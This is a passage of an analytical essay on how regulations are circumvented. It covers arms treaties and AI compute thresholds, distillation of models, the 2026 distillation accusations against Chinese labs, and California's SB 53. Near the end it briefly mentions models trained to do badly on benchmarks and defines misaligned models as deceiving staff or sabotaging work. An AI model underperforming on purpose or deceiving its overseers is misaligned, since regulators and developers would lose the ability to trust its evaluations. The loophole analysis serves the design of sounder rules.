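The limit later got in the way of the United States' own exports. The Reaper, an armed drone, far exceeds both numbers. The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slow drones, but they did not agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would on its own treat selected drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as if they belonged to the looser tier. In September 2025 it began to review exports of large drones the way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover.

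Both changes are defensible. A Reaper resembles a slow aircraft more than a ballistic missile, and China, which is not a member, was already selling armed drones to countries that the United States refused to supply. But the members had agreed on range and payload, and the United States added speed by itself. Another exporter can now add whichever third characteristic suits its product.

### Bombers, missile tubes and training silos

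New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on bombers in peacetime, so a count there would usually have been zero. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. An American B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles, so fifty B-52s could deliver a thousand warheads but count as fifty. The rule was easy to verify, but it let a country add weapons for its bombers without using up more of its limit.

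The treaty also allowed each side 800 launchers and nuclear bombers, deployed or not. When this limit took effect in February 2018, the United States declared exactly 800. Russia objected that the Americans had reached that number partly by converting 56 missile tubes on submarines and 41 B-52s in ways they could reverse. It also complained that they had renamed four missile silos as training launchers, a category Russia said the treaty did not contain. Counting all of these would have put the American total at 901.

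The United States replied that it had complied in full. The treaty required a converted launcher to be unable to fire a missile, or a converted bomber to be unable to use nuclear weapons, but it did not require the conversion to be irreversible. The treaty's wording strongly supports the US answer. Russia was concerned about what would happen after the treaty ended, when bolted-down tubes would matter more than the count.

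The Washington Naval Treaty had been stricter about discarded ships. Countries had to sink them, break them up or strip them for use as targets. France and Italy could each keep two old battleships as training ships, but had to remove and destroy the conning towers, the armoured posts from which officers commanded the ship in battle. Drafters who want a conversion to last can name the part that the owner must destroy.

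Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with the conversion dispute unresolved. OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026) notes that no agreement then capped the two largest nuclear arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century. According to Space War, there was no immediate sign in May that the two governments would renew the treaty.

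### Bunching as evidence

When a rule applies to many objects, gaming can show up in statistics even if nobody admits to it. There may be an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a line, often with a shortage on the other side, a pattern economists call bunching. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), by Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, examines bunching in Japanese cars.

Japan set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. A manufacturer whose car sat just below a step could make it a little heavier and face an easier target. Ito and Sallee plotted the weights of cars on the Japanese market and found sharp spikes exactly at the steps. To estimate how many cars manufacturers had made heavier because of the rule, they fitted a smooth curve to the weights away from each step, as an estimate of the distribution without the rule, and compared the spikes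 with it. They concluded that manufacturers had added weight to about 10% of cars, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so this response worked against the policy's purpose.

When the government changed the schedule during the period Ito and Sallee studied, the spikes disappeared from the old steps and appeared at the new ones. This is good evidence that manufacturers were responding to the schedule, rather than favouring certain weights for other reasons such as round numbers or shared parts.

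This is strong evidence that the rule changed the designs, but much weaker evidence about anyone's intent. Some cars would have weighed that much anyway, and the method estimates how many were made heavier without identifying which ones. A spike by itself also doesn't show whether manufacturers were circumventing a rule or obeying it as intended. Adding weight to a car worked against the purpose of the Japanese rule, whereas a manufacturer that shortens a missile's range to 290 km may have done just what the export regime's members wanted.

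Bunching is also useful evidence only when the reported figures are honest and there are many cases. Japan declared a weight of 10,000 tons for heavy cruisers that weighed more, so a chart of declared weights would have shown a cluster at the limit and hidden the violation. Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by misreporting how deep its ships sat in the water. A single case, such as the RS-26, can't show a pattern, and limits on the few largest AI training runs will have the same problem. In such cases an investigator needs design records or evidence of what the maker does once the limit no longer applies, as with the longer-range BrahMos.

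## Counting training compute and combining models

A large training run is fairly visible, but nothing directly counts the operations it uses. The developer calculates the total from other figures, so the law has to say which operations to include. If it leaves some out, developers can shift more of their work into those operations without raising the total.

### What each threshold counts

| Rule | Number | What goes into the total |
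|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including the main training run, synthetic data and fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | Any process that adjusts a model's parameters, counted run by run |

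Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The longer description comes from Recital 111. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, conclude from the recital that fine-tuning "likely" counts in the EU, though trivial amounts may not. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include an annex on training compute, but according to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding either.

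The recital counts compute only up to deployment, so it is open to argument whether updates made after release count. California's total, as Orrick describes it, has no such cut-off.

The recital lists synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, but whether to count the compute used to generate it is already disputed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend leaving most of it out, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can't easily tell who generated it or how much compute that took. They would count it only when the data depends on the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so a rule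 that left out the self-play would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

That test is sensible for a technical study, but it contradicts the recital. A company that generates large amounts of reusable data would get a much lower compute total by following the study than by following the recital.

MIRI's draft sets its compute limits for each training run. Below the ban, it requires any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to be reported, with the code and data, and to use only approved techniques. The text of Article IV also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but the drafters' notes describe this range as "reporting but not approval". Negotiators would have to correct this contradiction, because a government that wanted to start training without permission could cite the notes. The article also doesn't specify whether compute from successive runs on one model is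 counted together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of runs, but only if the text prevails over the notes.

The limits are deliberately low. In a post on the web forum LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the 10²⁴ limit is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, and estimates that a training run at that limit would cost around a million dollars. It argues that the limit should leave a wide margin because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence.

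The draft would require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, whether the chips are in one place or work together over a network. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that advances in distributed training could weaken this definition, and cites a proposed limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible remedy.

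### Two ways to measure a training run

Erben and colleagues describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% for a language model. The second method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

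A token is a word or a fragment of one. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones count.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a plausible length for such a run.

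The two methods don't always agree so well. Across 23 comparisons, their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. They propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product. But their annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. If the two methods put a model at 0.85 × 10²⁶ and 1.19 × 10²⁶, the geometric mean is just over a limit of 10²⁶ and the harmonic mean is just under it.

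The study's proposal would also excuse developers from tracking minor operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. That is about the size of the measurement error, so the exemption makes little difference for the study's purposes. But under a ban, a developer whose tracked operations reached the limit could do almost 25% more training than the limit allows.

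Number formats raise a further problem because chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The study sensibly counts an operation as one operation whatever the format, except in experimental networks that replace most multiplications with simple additions. For these, it suggests that the 6 in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16, but it derives that figure from energy use, not from a count of operations. MIRI's draft is harder to exploit here because it counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

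Comparing two estimates can expose a developer who is careless or falsifies only one of them, but it is much less useful against one who falsifies the inputs to both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, without an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies could supply billing and usage records, but Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and that some developers own the ones they use.

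### Model expansion

An accurate count of training compute can still understate a model's capabilities if the developer has found a way to get more from each operation. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to do this, including fine-tuning and distillation.

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a model it has already trained, then continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. An expanded model that used just under 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore match one trained from scratch with between 1.25 × 10²⁵ and about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

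A cumulative rule solves part of this problem because it counts the original training as well as the expansion, but it doesn't correct for the compute that expansion saves. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, which in the EU would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious.

The evidence is too weak to support either number. The 76% comes from an image-recognition model, and most of the other figures come from BERT and early GPT models, which are much smaller than any model these laws regulate. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that nobody designed the experiments to measure such savings. A special threshold would also need a definition of "expansion", which would give developers a reason to call the same work something else.

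### Moving computation from training to use

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. The extra computing used to answer questions does not add to the training total.

To measure the trade-off between training and inference compute, Pistillo and Villalobos first estimate how much inference compute a model normally needs. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. The compute needed to generate one token grows in proportion to the size. Normal inference compute per token therefore rises roughly with the square root of training compute, and a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP needs around 10¹¹ FLOP for each token.

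They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training. Beyond that, performance usually stops improving, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the normal inference may replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. They would convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. On the general estimate, a 10²⁴ model that used 10¹⁴ operations where 10¹¹ would be normal could count as a 10²⁶ model. (Their own example uses 10¹⁵ and calls this three orders of magnitude, though it is four.)

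These estimates draw on analyses from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning models were common. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves raise the objection that a thousandfold increase in the cost of every request would ruin most commercial services. The increase would matter much less to someone who needed to answer one hard question and was willing to pay for it once.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training compute no longer determines the capability of the most advanced models, because of inference scaling, tools and memory. The paper classifies possible controls but does not measure how much inference compute now substitutes for a given amount of training compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos's figures remain a rough guide to an older generation of models.

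A legislature should not write such an exchange rate into a threshold. The rate varies by several orders of magnitude between tasks, and the customer often decides how long a model works on a question, so changing a setting could make a legal model illegal. Erben and colleagues leave ordinary inference out of the training total because it happens downstream of the developer, but they count inference that a developer uses as part of training, such as AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

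Separate duties on those who run models are more workable, and Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce them. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of these methods, but none is adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which a regime like MIRI's would already monitor. This would no longer be reassuring if smaller clusters became sufficient.

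Better training methods also weaken a fixed compute threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years at those rates, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what had previously taken between 9 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A legislature can't choose a lasting threshold when the range is that wide, so it needs a way to change the number.

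### Three models behind one interface

So far we have counted the training compute of a single model. Suppose Northgate, in a country with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, trains three specialist models on 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. One writes software, one answers scientific questions and one plans long tasks. Customers see a single chat window, and a small program behind it sends each request to the most suitable model, or to all three in turn.

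Whether Northgate has passed the limit depends on the unit the limit applies to and on how the company made the models. It may have trained all three separately, or it may have trained a common base with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then used another 10²⁵ on each specialist.

| Unit of account | Trained separately | Built from a common base |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| The system | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
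| The developer | 1.2 × 10²⁶, plus everything else it trains | 6 × 10²⁵, plus everything else it trains |

The last column counts the common base once, as Erben and colleagues recommend for merged models. Counting it three times would put the system over the limit, even though Northgate trained the base only once.

**Counting by model** covers the single very large model that most legislators had in mind but misses Northgate's product. It burdens few people needlessly, though it can cover a large but harmless model, such as one that forecasts the weather. SB 53 avoids this by covering only models designed for general use.

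**Counting by system** catches Northgate if it trained the models separately. But it could also catch a small software firm that rents two models from different suppliers, each trained on 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and offers them to hospitals through one interface. That firm has trained no models and may not know how much compute its suppliers used. Its total would also change whenever it added or dropped a translation model. The count would still miss a customer who buys the three specialists separately and connects them at home.

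**Counting by developer** makes it pointless to keep a family of models formally separate. It also penalises a university or a large company for having many unrelated projects. Twenty-five models of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would use up the limit, even though none comes near it alone. If the rule ignores affiliates, Northgate can give each specialist to a different subsidiary.

California uses compute to decide whether a model is a frontier model, and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Those duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $500 million, according to a summary of the bill by PolicyRisk. The revenue test exempts small firms from these duties, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid them by splitting up. Neither provision solves the problem of Northgate's three models, because each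 is still below the compute threshold.

It isn't obvious that several models used together should count as one. Three models of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP are not equivalent to one model of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and Erben and colleagues argue that a group of models typically has no capabilities that its members lack. Ansari takes nearly the opposite view of models connected to tools and to each other, arguing that much of the capability comes from the connections. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that research on combining models shows a group can outperform each of the individually permitted models in it.

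Under their counting rules, the compute total can depend heavily on how a combination of models is labelled. They would not add up the compute of models that stay separate behind an interface. If Northgate used the three models as the starting point for a "mixture of experts", a single model that activates different parts of itself for different inputs, they would count only the largest, 4 × 10²⁵. If it merged them into one set of parameters, they would add the unique compute of each and reach 1.2 × 10²⁶. They concede that the rule for mixtures could let a developer hide compute, but they accept the risk because they have seen no sign that anyone does this. That may be good enough for a reporting threshold, but a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to hide compute.

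The best starting point is to count training compute separately for each model, and to add the totals together when one developer or its affiliates trained the models to work as a single product. This rule would cover Northgate but not the hospital firm. It would miss models that someone else combines later, which a regulator can find only by testing the system people use.

### Compute as a first filter

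Critics would go further and stop relying on compute. Ansari cites Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that a threshold ignores how people use a model after training. Events since then have strengthened her argument, and all the loopholes described above depend on the weaknesses she identified.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. A limit on spending would measure much the same thing less precisely, because someone would have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count, and the price of computation keeps falling. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, come closer to measuring what legislators care about. But a developer can run them only on a model that already exists, and can train or instruct the model to do badly.

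*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, co-written by Pistillo, recommends using a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Developers can estimate compute before training, and regulators can at least partly check it afterwards. A threshold also exempts nearly all developers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

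A compute threshold's mistakes are easier to correct when it serves as a filter than when it serves as a ban. The EU uses its threshold as a filter and can correct errors in either direction, model by model. A developer banned from training has no model to test, so it can't prove that the model would have been safe. A developer that gets around the ban already has the model by the time anyone finds out.

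This difference helps explain why experts who all favour thresholds recommend such different numbers. Erben and colleagues want to raise the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and they suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced. MIRI wants 10²⁴, a hundred times lower than Erben and colleagues' figure, because its limit has to stop a dangerous model before anyone knows how much compute it would take. A drafter who takes a number from one kind of rule and uses it in the other will probably set the threshold far too high or too low.

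The case for keeping compute as the filter is strong, mainly because the figure is available early. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows the size of its main training run with high confidence from about two weeks to a few days before the run begins. A regulator told then can still ask questions, arrange tests or object before there is a finished model for anyone to copy.

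## Distilled, merged and fine-tuned models

A ban on a model may not cover its derivatives, the models that people make from it by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A drafter can try to cover derivatives by counting the compute used to train the original model, giving them the original's legal status or testing what they can do. How well each approach works depends on what the derivative inherits from the original.

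### What a derivative inherits

A fine-tuned model starts as a complete copy of its parent, with everything the parent learned. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities, but it can greatly improve a narrow one. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training.

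Some developers now use much more compute for training after the main run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning, or about a quarter as much as the main training run used.

Merging models, for instance by averaging their parameters, takes almost no computation compared with training. The merged model can combine the original models' abilities, but Erben and colleagues note that the gains are not proportional to the compute that went into them.

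Distillation requires only the teacher model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, not a copy of its parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this or similar ways can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Companies routinely distill their own models. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, cheaper and faster versions distilled from larger Gemini models.

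### Three affiliates and the one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original counted as a systemic risk, so does the new model.

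Suppose a company releases a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Three affiliates in another corporate group modify it one after the other, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each adds 30% of the base model's compute and stays below a third, but together they add 90%. If each affiliate compares its work with the model it received, the shares are 30%, 23% and 19%.

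The guidelines have no rule for adding together modifications made by different companies. They treat later work by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, so the plan would fail if the affiliates were working for the company that trained the base model. They also treat a company that has a model developed for it as the provider, which might make the last affiliate responsible for the work of the other two. Both arguments require the Commission to prove who was working for whom. A simpler rule would add up all modifications since the original training, whoever made them, and require each modifier to pass on the running total with the model.

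If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, the limit drops to a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each affiliate would exceed it. An affiliate that knows the original model's compute can therefore do three times as much training before it takes on any duties.

One third is also a high threshold. An outside company could give a model proportionally as much extra training as DeepSeek gave R1 and still stay below it. Much smaller modifications can matter too. Erben and colleagues describe a stage of preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that people or other models rate highly. This stage used about one part in 80,000 of the original compute and improved average test scores only slightly, but they warn that such methods can strengthen the specific abilities that matter for systemic risk. The Commission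 accepts that few modifications now reach a third and describes its test as mainly forward-looking.

The European Commission's guidelines also don't make clear whether some merged models have a provider at all. The Commission counts the compute behind all the parameters that go into a merged model, so if an independent developer merges two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. But a developer who modifies a model becomes its provider only by using more than one third of the original model's training compute, and merging uses almost none.

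### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower cutoff, counting fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one stage or several. They designed the proposal for a since-revoked American executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The figure comes from research on how a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that loss varies by about 1% for random reasons, so it has to fall by about 2% before one can be confident that a model has improved. They take loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The compute needed, as a multiple of the original, is then:

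0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. The calculation is correct, but their example is wrong. They write that models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall within the American threshold of 10²⁶. Adding 15% to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10²⁵. To reach the threshold, it would need another 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times its original training compute. They may have taken 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the model's own compute.

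The 15% figure is the smallest general improvement that a test can reliably detect, so it is a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. It also lets a company train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tune it with another 14% and finish at 1.13 × 10²⁶ without legally crossing the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos oppose counting all fine-tuning because so many people do it. But few people fine-tune models that close to the threshold, so a drafter could keep the 15% allowance for smaller models and count all fine-tuning for those near it.

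### The unreleased teacher

Suppose a country forbids companies to release any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Northgate trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps it in-house. It then uses the teacher's answers to train a student with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit, and sells the student. If distillation reduced the compute needed by the full factor of ten, the student could match a model trained from scratch with as much compute as the teacher. Ten is an upper estimate, but even a factor of five would let the student match a model trained from scratch at the limit.

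Whether the ban covers the student model depends on which compute the law counts. Suppose the teacher model has a trillion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens of training data. That takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token.

| What the law counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Its training and the generation of its data | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
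| Both of these and the teacher's training | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

The European Commission counts the first two. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train a distillation teacher. They also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public data. Northgate could therefore lower its total slightly by publishing the teacher's answers, though its competitors could then use them.

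Counting the teacher's training would stop Northgate, but it would also push a tiny translation model's total above 2 × 10²⁶ if it was distilled from the same teacher. A developer who buys training data may not know which model generated it. A drafter could avoid most of these problems by counting the teacher only when the student's developer or an affiliate controls it, and by exempting very small students.

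### Passing on the parent's status

California's legislature tried to write derivatives into SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it applied to "covered" models, which had used more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its definition of a covered model derivative included:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning
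- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model. Every derivative the bill listed began as a copy, so the definition would have missed Northgate's student model, which has its own parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos also conclude that fine-tuning would not have counted if the original model was below the threshold. The three affiliates could therefore have kept training their model without the bill ever covering it.

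MIRI's draft agreement avoids that gap, because its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training applies whatever the size of the original model. Each of the three affiliates would exceed that limit ninetyfold. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Governments can't stop people using them, but they might be able to stop large modifications. The draft can also cover distillation, because a student trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only approved techniques, and inspectors can examine its training data.

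| Rule | The three affiliates | Northgate's student |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guidelines | Each stays below one third | Above the EU threshold, but the teacher's training doesn't count |
| SB 1047 | Not covered, because the base model was below 10²⁶ | Not covered, because it is not a copy |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | All the fine-tuning counts, for a total of 5.7 × 10²⁵ | Up to 2 × 10²⁶ after adjusting for reuse |
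| MIRI's draft | Banned | Banned, at 20 times the training limit |

The main objection to inherited status is that it would affect too many people. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Most of the people who made these versions could not carry out the safety tests expected of a large company, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes Llama to write recipes has no reason to.

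This is a good argument against passing on all the duties attached to a lawful model. It is much weaker when the parent model is illegal, because nobody should have a copy to modify. Derivatives are hardest to deal with when a ban comes after a model's release, because thousands of people already hold derivatives that were lawful when they made them. MIRI proposes allowing continued use and restricting large modifications. This is more realistic than trying to recall the derivatives, but it leaves people free to make small modifications that might be dangerous.

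### Testing the derivative

A regulator could ignore a model's ancestry and test the model itself. That would spare the recipe writer and could catch a dangerous student model whose teacher nobody can identify. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to measure how far a modified model has changed. An evaluator can compare its abilities, or its answers to individual questions, with those of the original. With less work, the evaluator can estimate the change from the amount of compute or data used in the modification, once experiments have shown how well those amounts predict it.

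They let policymakers decide how much change makes a new model. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. This is a problem for the one-third rule and the 15% proposal, which both use compute to predict change.

Measuring how much a model has been changed can help determine whether it is a new model, but not how dangerous it is. An exact copy of a banned model is unchanged and just as dangerous as the original. A prohibition should therefore require derivatives to be tested for the ability it is meant to prevent, and should cover exact copies without a test.

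### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a committee of the US House of Representatives a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to written testimony by Mahmood. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

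In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's AI lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

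The US government made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo alleged "industrial-scale" distillation by mainly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

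China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

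The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate, and so do the American agencies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But Google distils its own models, while the Chinese companies are accused of using fake accounts to distil other companies' models. If the accusations are true, they secretly broke a contract or an access rule, which is closer to a concealed violation than to circumvention. Anthropic's public figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

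The American response has consisted mostly of warnings. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the government considered putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for aiding China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the United States had not blacklisted Chinese developers of open-weight models over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Anthropic introduced its own safeguards and said that, in early results, they cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes.

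These figures suggest that a compute limit can do little about this kind of distillation, though they don't show how much ability the Chinese models gained. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than 1% of the EU's threshold and just under MIRI's limit on further training.

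### Showing where a model came from

Inherited status is enforceable only if someone can show that one model came from another. This is easiest for a fine-tuned model. Light fine-tuning changes most parameters only slightly, so an investigator who has both models can compare them and find a resemblance that separate training would not produce. Merged models can also resemble their parents. The comparison becomes less reliable after heavy retraining, or if someone has rearranged the parameters to disguise their origin, and it is impossible if the developer won't hand over the parameters.

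A student model's parameters need not resemble its teacher's, so an investigator has to examine the student's answers or training data. Similar mistakes or phrasing may raise suspicion, but two models can also pick these up from the same public text, some of which other models wrote. The training data may not help either, because synthetic data is so hard to trace. The teacher's owner may have logs that show who queried the teacher, but not what they did with the answers. When the teacher is unreleased, as Northgate's is, its owner holds all the logs and has no reason to share them.

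A drafter can make up for some of this by requiring developers to record which models they started from and where they got any synthetic data. The rule could then require a large developer that can't produce those records to show that its model does not derive from a prohibited one. Small developers should not face the same presumption, since many of them download datasets whose origin they can't trace.

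## Disputes over whether a capability has been reached

If a rule depends on what a model can do, somebody has to define the capability and decide whether the model has it. For the most advanced models, the developer usually does both. A developer can then avoid a duty by concluding that its model lacks the capability, without redesigning the product or splitting up a training run.

### How California enforces companies' own rules

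SB 53 gives these decisions legal weight but leaves them to the developer. The statute, reproduced in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability. The law does not set those thresholds or the safeguards that should follow from them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

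A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to let a company adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it and publish the change afterwards.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception doesn't cover violations of the framework itself, so a company that has failed to meet one of its own requirements has a strong reason to argue that the requirement never applied.

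### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

This argument arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies that label to a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks. For models with High cyber capability, the framework's table of thresholds and safeguards requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

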